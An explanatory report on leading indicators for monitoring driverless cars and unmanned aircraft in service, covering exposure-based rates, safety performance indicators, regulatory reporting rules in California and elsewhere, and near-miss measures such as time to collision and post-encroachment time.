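# Leading indicators for monitoring autonomous vehicles and aircraft in continuous operation

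## What a leading indicator is and why crash counts come too late

A leading indicator is a measure that an operator can track before anyone gets hurt and that should rise when the risk of harm rises. Candidates include hard braking to avoid a pedestrian, a drone drifting out of its assigned corridor and a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus. A lagging indicator is a count of harm that has already happened, such as crashes, injuries or deaths. Safety managers in factories and airlines have long used both. Operators of driverless cars and unmanned aircraft also need both, but their task is harder because their software keeps changing while the fleet runs.

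Neither count is very informative without exposure, the amount of activity in which the event could have happened. A fleet that doubles its mileage will roughly double its crashes with no change in how well it drives. Exposure is usually measured in miles for cars and flight hours for aircraft, but these are not always the best measures. For school-bus violations, the exposure is encounters with school buses. A fleet that did most of its driving in July would have few violations per mile because few school buses run then. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020) similarly criticizes the usual rate of disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over from the automation, because it gives a mile of empty rural interstate the same weight as a mile of city traffic.

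### The vocabulary of road and air

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 regulations, supplies most of the definitions for road vehicles. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, at Level 3, 4 or 5 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as certain road types, weather or hours of the day.

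Fallback is the response when the system suffers a failure that affects its driving or the vehicle leaves its ODD. A human user either takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, or the ADS brings it to that condition itself. A minimal risk condition is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk can remain, since a car stopped in a live lane is a new hazard.

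The California DMV also distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers, two roles that news reports tend to merge. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or revised goals, or alerts it that it needs to fall back, but does not drive it. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. The difference matters for monitoring because one assistant can serve many vehicles in turn, which makes the assistants' workload itself relevant to safety.

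The California text has no aviation terms, but its terms have counterparts in aviation. A remote pilot at a ground station may do anything from flying an unmanned aircraft by hand to supervising one that flies itself. Lost link is the loss of the radio connection through which the pilot commands the aircraft, which then follows a preloaded plan to hold, return or land. A contingency landing, at an alternate site, is the closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition. But a car can usually stop within seconds, whereas an aircraft has to stay up until it reaches a place to land, so its remaining energy and its distance from the next site are part of its safety margin. This report uses "operating envelope" to mean the limits on either machine, which are its ODD, its physical limits, and its assigned route or airspace volume.

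### How slow a signal deaths are

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its true death rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It assumes that deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, so the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%, which happens when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.

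The human benchmark comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. A fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2025 rate) to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than the national average. The required mileage rises as human driving gets safer; at the 2024 rate, it was 252 million.

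Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate a requirement of 275 million failure-free miles, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* and many other articles repeated. At today's rate, one death raises the requirement to about 431 million miles and two deaths raise it to about 572 million, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and then 6.30.

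Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far more miles than showing it is no worse. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, drivers at the human rate would cause about 54 deaths and a fleet 20% safer about 43. The gap of 11 is roughly 1.65 times the square root of 43, which is the margin that a one-sided 95% test requires. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this kind of calculation relies on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The same paper lists estimates of 5 billion miles from Volvo for a 50% improvement and 30 billion from Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, for 99.9%. The required mileage depends heavily on the assumptions, but changing them does not seem to make the method practical. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020)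 reworked RAND's problem with several Bayesian approaches and still found the required mileage "prohibitively high".

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest driverless fleet. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is about the distance that the rule of three requires a fleet to drive without a death to show that it is safer than the national average. The company says that this is too little for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category. The national average is also a crude benchmark for a fleet concentrated in a few cities, and Waymo advises against using it. Among the states where its cars run, NHTSA's 2025 estimates range from 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in Georgia to 1.50 in Arizona, which would put the death-free requirement between 294 million miles and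 200 million.

Another problem is that those 271 million miles were driven by many versions of the software. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from Mobileye, asks what happens to a mileage argument when "a single line of code has changed". Taken literally, this objection would throw away all road experience after every patch, which is surely too strong. Waymo defends pooling the miles on the ground that splitting them by release would reduce statistical power. The pooled figure is reasonable evidence of whether the technology has reduced crashes so far, but it is poor evidence of whether last month's release made things worse, which is what someone running a monitoring programme has to find out.

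A release may not be in service long enough for deaths to show whether it is safe. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on Waymo's collisions with gates and chains describes a release dated 7 November 2024 that had reached the whole fleet by 26 December, seven weeks later. If, for illustration, a release then ran on the whole fleet for another seven weeks, it would cover some 28 million miles at the "over 4 million miles weekly" that Waymo reports. That is about a tenth of what the rule of three requires. A release exactly as deadly as the average human driver would be expected to cause 0.3 deaths in that time, and one twice as deadly would still have a 54% chance of causing none. Seven weeks without a death would be surprising only if the release were around ten times as deadly as the average human driver.

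Injury crashes accumulate much faster, so some crash counts are still useful. Waymo gives its rate of crashes with any reported injury as 0.67 per million miles, or about 19 in the same seven weeks. If the true rate doubled, the count would probably show it within that period, though only after people had been hurt. That speed also depends on having a very large fleet and counting all injury crashes together. An operator driving 50,000 miles a week at the same rate would wait about 30 weeks for a single injury crash. Even in a large fleet, the total can hide a fault confined to one situation, such as freeway construction zones.

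The same formula works for aircraft, with flight hours in place of miles. To show an accident rate no worse than 1 in 100,000 flight hours, an operator needs about 300,000 hours without an accident and without material changes to the aircraft or its software.

### Seconds, hours and weeks

Leading indicators cover three time scales. Those on the scale of seconds describe a single vehicle or aircraft: the time left before a collision at current speeds, a sensor that no longer detects its surroundings, or a growing position error that brings it closer to the edge of its corridor. A human supervisor is unlikely to react in time, so the machine has to measure and respond by itself.

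Over minutes to hours, the unit to monitor is an operations centre or a sector, a volume of airspace that is managed as a whole and can safely hold a limited amount of traffic. The queue of vehicles waiting for remote assistance, or the list of aircraft due to enter a sector in the next half hour, can grow even while every vehicle and aircraft behaves correctly. At this scale, supervisors have time to slow departures or bring in staff if they notice early that the load is rising.

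Over weeks, monitoring tracks rates across the whole fleet, such as violations per thousand encounters or departures from the envelope per million miles. These rates can rise by chance, so detecting a real rise calls for statistical alarms rather than someone's impression of a chart. The same event can matter on all three timescales. A car that enters a closed lane needs to stop immediately, may need a remote assistant within minutes, and adds one to a count that may lead to the whole fleet being taken off freeways a month later.

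The indicators fall into four families: near misses; departures from the operating envelope; rule violations and cases where the system cannot satisfy two rules at once; and overload of airspace sectors and remote-operations centres. An indicator that crosses its threshold can trigger fallback, handover to a human, or restriction of the whole fleet or operation. Some developers tie such thresholds to claims in their safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and call them safety performance indicators. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) proposed a list that shares traffic infractions and near misses with these families but also includes disengagements. Disengagements made sense as a measure for test cars with a safety driver, but they largely disappear when nobody is at the wheel, and requests for remote help are probably the closest substitute.

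Regulators can also act on such signals before anyone is hurt. California DMV defines an "imminent hazard" as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue unrestricted until an investigation is complete. The department used the term on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after repeated incursions into construction zones. Waymo said the recent construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

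### The assumption that precursors and accidents share causes

The use of leading indicators assumes that minor events and serious accidents have the same causes. The classic version of this idea is the accident triangle of Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Heinrich concluded in 1931, from work with around 1,500 organisations, that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. By this reasoning, a manager who monitors the accidents without injuries has plenty of warning before a major injury.

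*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), a study of more than 25,000 workplaces, separates two tenets that later writers drew from the triangle: that less severe events outnumber more severe ones in a triangular ratio, and that both have similar causes. A monitoring programme needs a fixed ratio only if it is used to convert near misses into predicted deaths. But the precursors it tracks must always share some cause with the severe events, because otherwise they can rise or fall while the danger stays the same.

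Critics have disputed both. Judith Erickson, a safety consultant quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, doubts that Heinrich's work counts as research. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls it a myth of the safety profession that reducing the frequency of accidents reduces severe injuries to the same degree. The main objection is that minor and severe events often have different causes. For example, better gloves can halve the number of cut fingers in a warehouse without reducing the risk of a fatal forklift accident.

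Driverless cars give some reason to take the objection seriously. Of the crashes Waymo must report to the federal regulator, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A count of such bumps is probably a poor measure of the risk to a child stepping out from behind a school bus. The ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes does not look constant either. Waymo's published reductions imply about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injury among some 183 with any injury, or 1 in 61. The benchmark for human drivers over the same distance implies about 58 in 1,024, or 1 in 18. Three events are very few, and the two data sets record minor injuries differently, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones.

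Precursors can still be useful, but each measure needs its own evidence that fleets, places or periods with more of the precursor later have more of the harm. Researchers have usually tested this link on human drivers and crewed flights, so there must also be evidence that it holds for automated vehicles or aircraft. Without such evidence, an operator can improve the measure without reducing the risk. For instance, software tuned to brake more gently will produce fewer hard-braking events whether or not it detects pedestrians any sooner.

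## Choosing indicators and defining them so that they can be counted

Driverless cars and drones log far more data than anyone can chart. Starting from a hazard is a sounder way to choose indicators than monitoring whatever the software already records. The operator writes out the chain of events that leads from a cause to an injury and picks a step that can be measured. The operator then defines what counts as an event and what counts as exposure, and states which safety claim would be false if the rate were too high.

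### A worked example: the pedestrian detected late

Suppose the hazard is that a robotaxi hits a pedestrian because its software detected her too late to stop. Once she comes into view of the sensors, the software has to detect an object, recognise it as a person, predict that she will step into the road, decide to yield, and brake. Each of these steps can fail separately. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), a report by the transport consultancy TRL for Britain's Department for Transport, lists eight kinds of perception failure, including late detection, wrong classification, a classification that keeps changing, and failure to predict where the object is going.

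An operator that measures only how quickly its software detects objects can miss failures to classify them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path. Measuring detection time would probably have revealed nothing wrong. Counting objects whose classification changes rapidly might have revealed the problem, and Perren and colleagues suggest this count as one possible trigger for saving data.

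Late detection is measured at the moment when the software first holds a stable track of the pedestrian. The operator could count a detection as late when a pedestrian crossing the car's path was visible to the sensors from beyond the car's stopping distance, but the software first tracked them within it. A car at 25 mph covers 11.2 metres a second, so if it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 18 metres to stop. The operator would calculate this distance from the car's actual speed each time.

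The condition about visibility excludes cases such as a child who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, whom the vehicle could not have detected sooner. The likely fault there is driving too fast past parked vehicles, which needs its own measure. To establish when a pedestrian became visible, the operator can reprocess the recordings with slower, more accurate software that also uses later frames, and have people check a sample. The operator should count one event per pedestrian, because a track that is repeatedly lost and regained could otherwise be counted as ten events.

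An indicator also needs a measure of exposure to divide the count by, and the choice can reverse the trend. For example, a fleet might drive a million miles in January, mostly in suburbs, where 20,000 pedestrians cross its path and it detects 10 of them late. In March it drives the same distance, now mostly downtown, where 60,000 pedestrians cross and it detects 18 late. Late detections per million miles have risen by 80%, but per 10,000 crossings they have fallen from 5 to 3. The rate per crossing better reflects how well the software detects pedestrians. The rate per mile is still worth tracking, because the fleet now has more late detections and someone has to decide whether to accept that.

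If the car's own software counts the crossings, a pedestrian it never detects is missing from both the event count and the crossing count, so the rate looks better the more pedestrians the software misses. Both counts therefore have to come from the reprocessed recordings.

The last step is to link the rate to a claim, such as "the software detects visible pedestrians in time to stop in all but 4 of every 10,000 crossings". January's rate is above that limit and March's is not. However, January had 10 events where the claim allows 8, and chance could easily explain the difference, so the threshold needs a statistical basis before anyone acts on it.

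### Safety performance indicators

Now that the late-detection rate has a threshold and is tied to a claim, it is a safety performance indicator (SPI). ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, uses the term broadly for performance metrics that concern safety. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal contributor to the standard, has since proposed defining it more narrowly, as a metric, supported by evidence, that uses a threshold to test a claim in a safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case is flawed, even if no one has been hurt.

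A metric is a safety performance indicator (SPI) only if it is tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, an operator may track how often its cars jolt their passengers and set a target for it. If the cars miss the target, customers complain, but no safety claim fails, so the figure is an ordinary performance metric. The same signal could become an SPI if the safety case claimed that the cars rarely brake so abruptly that the driver behind cannot stop. An SPI can also be a lagging indicator, such as an injury-crash rate with a threshold.

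Koopman's definition seems more useful for a monitoring programme because it settles in advance what a bad number means. Under the broad definition, a company can track many safety metrics without ever saying which values would oblige it to change anything. The drawback is that the strict definition depends on the quality of the safety case. If the safety case makes no claim about construction zones, no SPI will cover them.

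Outsiders may never see these thresholds. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the standard requires an independent assessor but allows the assessor to work for the developer. The developer does not have to show the safety case to anyone else.

### RAND's four tests and the idea of roadmanship

Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a RAND study that Uber's self-driving group had requested, offer four tests for any proposed measure:

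- It should be valid, meaning closely tied to safety.
- It should be reliable, meaning well defined, objective and stable from one vehicle to the next.
- It should be feasible to collect at reasonable cost.
- It should be hard to manipulate.

They add that the link between a leading measure and crashes should not depend on circumstances, so a measure that predicts crashes at high speed but not at low speed is a poor one.

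The late-detection rate is probably valid, since it measures a step in the causal chain, although someone still has to show that fleets with more late detections go on to hit more pedestrians. It can be reliable within one company, but two companies with different reprocessing software would get different counts from identical driving. It is easy for the operator to collect but almost impossible for a regulator. It can also be manipulated, because whoever decides when a pedestrian counts as "visible" can lower the rate.

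RAND's researchers also wanted a broader measure than a collection of separate faults. They proposed "roadmanship", the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards that others create, whether or not the response is strictly legal. A measure of it should be based on physics rather than opinion, reflect unofficial as well as official rules of the road, and distinguish the road user who started a dangerous situation from the one who reacted to it. The last requirement rules out many possible measures, including a plain count of hard braking, because braking hard counts against a car even when it is the right response to another driver cutting in.

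Fraade-Blanar and colleagues judge that, of the existing candidates, violations of a safety envelope come closest to measuring roadmanship. The envelope is a boundary around the vehicle, set by distance, speed or time. The measure records how often something breaches the envelope, who was at fault and how quickly the vehicle restores it. They point to Mobileye's formal model of safe driving as one way to draw the boundary and assign responsibility, but acknowledge that the industry had no agreed definition of the envelope. Roadmanship is therefore more useful for checking whether other measures assign fault to the right party than as an indicator operators can already count.

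### Why disengagement counts fail

For years the best-known figure in the field was the number of disengagements, or takeovers by test drivers. The measure is feasible, since every test programme with a driver can easily log takeovers, but it does badly on the other criteria. According to Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, companies did not define or report disengagements uniformly, and the count depends on how a company trains its drivers and how much risk each driver tolerates. A falling count may show that the system is learning, but it does not show that the system is safe.

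A fleet's disengagement rate can fall even when its software has not improved. In a hypothetical fleet, the cars make 200 doubtful decisions over 100,000 miles, 20 of which would end in a collision if nobody stepped in. Cautious drivers take over in 180 cases, including all 20 dangerous ones, which gives 1.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The company then tells its drivers to wait until they are sure that a collision is coming. Over the next 100,000 miles, with the same software and traffic, they take over 40 times and catch 19 of the 20 dangerous decisions. The disengagement rate falls by 78%, but the fleet has one collision that its drivers would previously have prevented.

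Some companies tried to improve the disengagement count by simulating what would have happened without each takeover and counting only the takeovers that mattered. RAND's researchers argue that the count then varies with the simulator instead of the driver. Drivers may also take over too freely if they know that needless takeovers will not count. The researchers still argue that a company demonstrating that a finished system is ready for the public has to count takeovers along with crashes, because a takeover may be the only reason there was no crash.

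### The AVSC and TRL metric sets

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group that works with SAE International, published a list of metrics in 2021. According to Smart Cities Dive, its five parts are the severity and frequency of crashes, citable traffic violations, keeping a buffer around the vehicle, safe control of the vehicle in motion, and reaction time to objects and events. AVSC (2021) classifies some metrics as safety outcomes and others as predictive. It chose metrics that any company can calculate, regardless of its system's design. They are mainly meant to inform a manufacturer's decision to deploy a fleet and monitor it.

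TRL's measures serve a different purpose, as most of them trigger the vehicle to save data so that someone can investigate the event. TRL designed them for shuttles and pods travelling at up to 20 mph. The eight leading measures are exceeding the speed limit, exceeding a safe speed for the conditions, breaching the safety envelope, forward or backward jerk, sideways jerk, leaving the ODD, poor hazard identification or reaction, and the activation of systems such as forward-collision warning. Both sets cover the safety envelope and reactions. They overlap only partly on violations, because AVSC includes anything an officer could cite while TRL includes only speeding. None of AVSC's five types obviously corresponds to TRL's trigger for leaving the ODD.

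Perren and colleagues also checked their set against hazards. They identified 330 kinds of near collision, harsh manoeuvre and rapid evasion, and assessed whether each trigger could plausibly detect each kind. Triggers for breaches of the safety envelope and for exits from the ODD could each detect 67% of the kinds, while a trigger for exceeding the speed limit could detect 7%. These percentages don't reflect how often each kind of event happens, and a trigger may not reliably detect every kind it could plausibly detect. Even so, the exercise helps find blind spots, and an operator could repeat it for its own fleet in a few weeks.

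No leading measure could catch 19 of the 330, and all 19 were near collisions in which the vehicle's perception had failed. If a car doesn't detect a cyclist, it can't record that it passed too close to them. TRL suggests watching for symptoms of perception failure, such as objects that vanish and reappear or move in physically impossible ways. It accepts that when the car misses an object completely, the report has to come from outside the vehicle.

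TRL classes the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, the action that brings a vehicle to a safe stop, as a lagging measure. Under the definitions used here it is a leading indicator, because it can happen without any harm having occurred.

### What operators have to report

In the United States, the main federal reporting requirement covers crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order, last amended in June 2025, requires companies to report the most serious crashes within days and less serious ones monthly. The Order does not collect mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its reports alone.

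On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that companies would report system failures, immobilizations, hard braking and miles driven. The duties differ between test fleets, which come under its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and fleets in public service, which come under its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, but the announcement does not mention this.

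| Measure | Test fleets | Deployed fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-braking events | Monthly | No regular report; 12 months of events go in with the original permit application |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, at Levels 4 and 5 |
| System failures | Monthly, if a test driver is aboard | Quarterly, at Level 3 |
| Miles in automated mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | On NHTSA's timetable | On NHTSA's timetable |

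Section 227.66 of the testing rules defines hard braking as braking by the automated system at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second, with the car losing at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph). The company also reports what the system identified as the reason for braking, which can be "no recognized object", along with the distance and closing speed. The definition is good because anyone could apply it to a recording and get the same count. However, it applies only on roads with a posted limit of 35 mph or more, so it excludes a car that brakes violently for a child on a 25 mph residential street.

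The larger gap is that regular braking reports stop at deployment. A robotaxi company can therefore stop sending California its most useful leading indicator once its fleet carries the public and drives far more miles. The department can still ask for information after particular incidents, and since July 2026 police can issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations, but neither gives the department a rate it can track from month to month.

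An immobilization is a stop in an active travel lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. This definition excludes a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes until a remote assistant tells it how to proceed. Yet the reporting requirements list "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way a company may have cleared the lane. Two companies could interpret this differently in good faith, and the one that counted such stops would look worse because it would report more immobilizations.

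System-failure reports have replaced the old disengagement reports. A company must report each takeover made in response to a failure that affects the driving, whatever a simulation later predicts about the outcome. This rules out the filtering by simulation that RAND criticised, but the company still decides whether the driver was responding to a failure or was just nervous.

Countries at the United Nations have been negotiating a global regulation on automated driving systems that includes in-service monitoring. Under the proposals Perren and colleagues described in 2022, a manufacturer would report periodically, for instance every six months, and also as soon as its data showed the system performing worse than the manufacturer had declared before launch. Reportable events would include near-accidents, unplanned swerves, malfunctions and interventions by a remote supervisor, so the scheme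 would cover far more leading indicators than the American ones. A UN working party approved a draft regulation in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The regulation would affect operators only through the countries that apply it.

Britain has a legal framework for monitoring but has not yet set the detailed duties. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the government responsible for monitoring how authorised vehicles perform and lets it require data from companies. Ministers have planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. Under TRL's design for such a scheme, a company would have to tell the regulator immediately if an event showed that the safety case no longer held, just as it would after an injury crash. California has no such requirement, which would give SPIs regulatory force.

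Aviation has used SPIs for longer. Annex 19 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, requires states to make airlines, airports and other service providers check their safety performance against indicators and targets. It defines an indicator loosely, as a data-based parameter for monitoring and assessing safety performance, so an airline can meet the definition without linking the number to any claim in a safety case. Whether these duties apply to a drone operator depends largely on how its national authority certifies it.

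### How definitions go wrong

An event rate can have the wrong denominator even when the reports are complete. California's immobilization reports give the speed limit of the road, so an analyst can count the cars that stalled on freeways. The mileage reports give each vehicle's total miles but don't break them down by road type. If freeway stalls increase, the analyst cannot tell whether cars are stalling more often per freeway mile or driving more freeway miles. An operator has this breakdown and should record exposure in the same categories as events from the first day, because reconstructing it later takes a lot of work.

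If some events are recorded only when an outsider complains, their count depends on how many people are watching. Suppose a fleet commits 100 violations a month and the public reports 20. A week of news coverage might raise the reports to 60, tripling the count with no change in the driving. California's rule for deployed fleets has some of this problem, because a company's duty to report an immobilization begins after it receives notice of it.

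An operator can use outside reports to estimate how many violations its software misses, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the software finds 80 violations in a month and outsiders report 30, including 12 that the software also found. The software caught 40% of the violations that outsiders reported. If it caught the same share of all violations, there were about 200. This estimate assumes that the two sources find violations independently, which is rarely quite true. Both will tend to notice blatant violations, and in that case the real total is higher than 200. Reviewing randomly chosen trips is a better check, but it is slower.

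The hardest problem to prevent when designing an indicator is that people will try to improve the measure rather than safety itself. California's braking threshold is an example. From 35 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 17.5 metres once the brakes are on. A developer who capped braking at 4.9 metres per second squared would never have an event to report, but its cars would need 25 metres to stop. This can happen without any cynical intent. Engineers who see a monthly chart of hard braking will tune the software to reduce the count, and some of that tuning will reduce the safety margin.

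Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest combining measures so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. For example, an operator could track hard braking alongside the smallest gap the car left to any pedestrian. If braking became gentler because the car saw people sooner, the gaps would stay the same or widen, but they would shrink if the operator had capped how hard the car could brake. An operator should also keep its raw recordings so that it can recount earlier months when it changes a definition. Otherwise, the chart will jump on the day of the change, and nobody will be able to tell how much of the jump came from the driving.

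## Measuring near misses on the road

Surrogate safety measures, which stand in for crash risk, usually take account of speed and direction as well as distance, because distance alone is a poor guide to how close two road users came to a collision. A gap of half a metre is not a near miss when a car creeps up behind another in a queue, but it probably is when a car passes a cyclist at 50 mph.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the hierarchy that most of this research uses. Interactions are ordinary encounters between road users. Conflicts are interactions that approach a collision under some model of how both parties will move. Near misses are conflicts severe enough to deserve a review, usually because a measure has crossed a threshold. So the number of near misses in a month of driving depends on the measure, the threshold and the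 model of motion.

### Four measures and the encounters they suit

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and heading. For one car following another:

TTC = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

The gap is the distance from the front bumper of the car behind to the rear bumper of the car ahead. If the car behind is no faster than the car ahead, TTC is infinite. TTC suits encounters in which one vehicle follows another in a lane. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold.

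TTC assumes constant speeds, so it can miss an emergency as it begins. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 10 metres apart, when the leader starts to brake at 5 m/s². At that moment their speeds are still equal, so TTC is infinite, yet they will collide in 2 seconds if the follower does nothing. Modified TTC, which includes acceleration, is 2 seconds as soon as the braking starts.

Ordinary TTC also doesn't account for sideways movement, so it misses sideswipes. Two-dimensional TTC projects each vehicle's outline forward and finds when the outlines first overlap, so it suits lane changes, turns and crossings. Its accuracy depends on how the outlines are projected, especially for long vehicles. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 30 collisions between a car and an articulated lorry cutting in. An existing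 two-dimensional formula, which assumes that both vehicles point the same way, identified 7 of the 15 sideswipes, while a version that gave the tractor and the trailer their own headings identified 14.

TTC does not show how hard a driver has to brake. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds, and so does a car 4 metres behind and closing at 2 m/s. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) separates them. It is the constant braking that would bring the car behind down to the speed of the car ahead just before contact:

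DRAC = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

The car closing at 10 m/s needs to decelerate at 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 m/s², which takes a firm press on the brake. The car closing at 2 m/s needs only 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 m/s², which its driver can probably achieve by easing off the accelerator. A monitoring programme that counts every TTC of 2 seconds or less would give the two encounters equal weight, although if nobody braked, one would end in an impact at 10 m/s and the other at 2 m/s.

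The formula assumes that braking starts immediately. With a delay of half a second, the faster-closing car has 15 metres left and must brake at 3.3 m/s². DRAC suits encounters that braking can resolve, such as coming up on slow or stationary traffic. An operator can compare it directly with the grip available. Braking at 2.5 m/s² is modest on dry asphalt but may be more than tyres can deliver on ice. DRAC is less useful when another car approaches from the side, because the best response may be to steer or speed up.

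Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross, such as those of a turning car and a pedestrian. It concerns the patch of road that both of them use:

PET = time the second road user enters the patch − time the first one leaves it

If a pedestrian steps clear of a car's path at 12.0 seconds and the car arrives there at 13.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. If both moved at constant speed and direction, they were never on a collision course, and the time to collision (TTC) was infinite throughout. PET requires no prediction, and Salah and colleagues describe it as fairly insensitive to tracking errors. But nobody can calculate it until the second road user has arrived, so it cannot trigger emergency braking in the same encounter. It also misses some frightening events, because a car that stops a metre short of a pedestrian and then waits for her to cross will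 have a long PET.

Hard braking can be detected from the vehicle's own speed alone. Deceleration is the fall in speed divided by the time it took, and braking counts as hard if deceleration passes a threshold, as in California's reporting rule for test fleets. This measure is suited to screening thousands of cars or roads where nobody has recorded the movements of other road users. However, because it measures the response rather than the danger, it misses cases where a car swerves or fails to react, and it counts harmless ones, such as braking for a plastic bag.

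A poorly chosen measure can miss most of the encounters an operator cares about. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on synthetic scenes built around simulated crashes. TTC flagged only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical, although 99% of its flags were correct. Time to accident, the time between the start of an evasive manoeuvre and the collision, flagged 97% of them, but only 9% of its flags were correct. One of the two labelling methods assumed that pedestrians could turn in any direction at any moment, so the labels probably include many people who were in little danger, but TTC alone still looks like a bad choice for pedestrians.

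### From recorded trajectories to a rate

To calculate a near-miss rate from recordings, an operator detects possible events, removes false ones, applies the right measure to each kind of encounter, has people review a sample and divides the number of near misses by exposure. Every step changes the result, so the operator has to use the same procedure for all the months it compares.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles in a month and its software flags 9,000 moments with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds. Many of these flags are repeats from the same encounter, because TTC can dip below the threshold several times as two vehicles approach each other. Grouping the flags by pair of road users leaves 2,000 encounters, and the operator keeps the lowest TTC from each.

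The next step is to remove false encounters caused by tracking errors. A tracking error of 1 metre between two frames a tenth of a second apart looks like a closing speed of 10 m/s, so a steady 15-metre gap appears to have a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds. Engineers smooth the tracks to reduce these errors. A Kalman filter, for example, predicts where an object should be in the next frame and blends that prediction with the new measurement.

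Smoothed data can still be implausible. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) smoothed trajectories recorded by automated test cars in Miami for *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, but their summary still lists relative accelerations between vehicles as extreme as −23 m/s². Ordinary tyres could hardly produce that, even if one car braked as hard as possible while the other sped up. Possible causes include tracking noise and the time step, which the paper gives as 0.01 seconds although the data contain ten frames a second. A check against physical limits would catch either fault.

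If such checks remove 700 of the 2,000 encounters, 1,300 remain. The operator should also look through some of the 700, because a filter that discards every broken track may discard real near misses. Salah and colleagues point out that tracking failures, such as swapped identities and short gaps, tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first.

To match the measure to the encounter, the operator needs software that can classify encounters as following, merging or crossing, usually using a map. The operator might then apply TTC and DRAC to following, two-dimensional TTC to merging and PET to crossing, each with its own threshold. Some routine manoeuvres also need to be excluded. For example, a car turning a corner slowly points briefly at the kerb. Anis and colleagues excluded such approaches by counting only kerb encounters that combined a short TTC with moderate or high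 speed.

People then review a random sample. For simplicity, suppose that TTC flagged all 1,300 remaining encounters. If reviewers watch 200 of them and judge 150 to be real near misses, the estimated total is about 975, with a 95% margin of sampling error of roughly 78 either way. Reviewers will disagree about some cases, so two people should judge part of the sample independently, without knowing which software version was driving.

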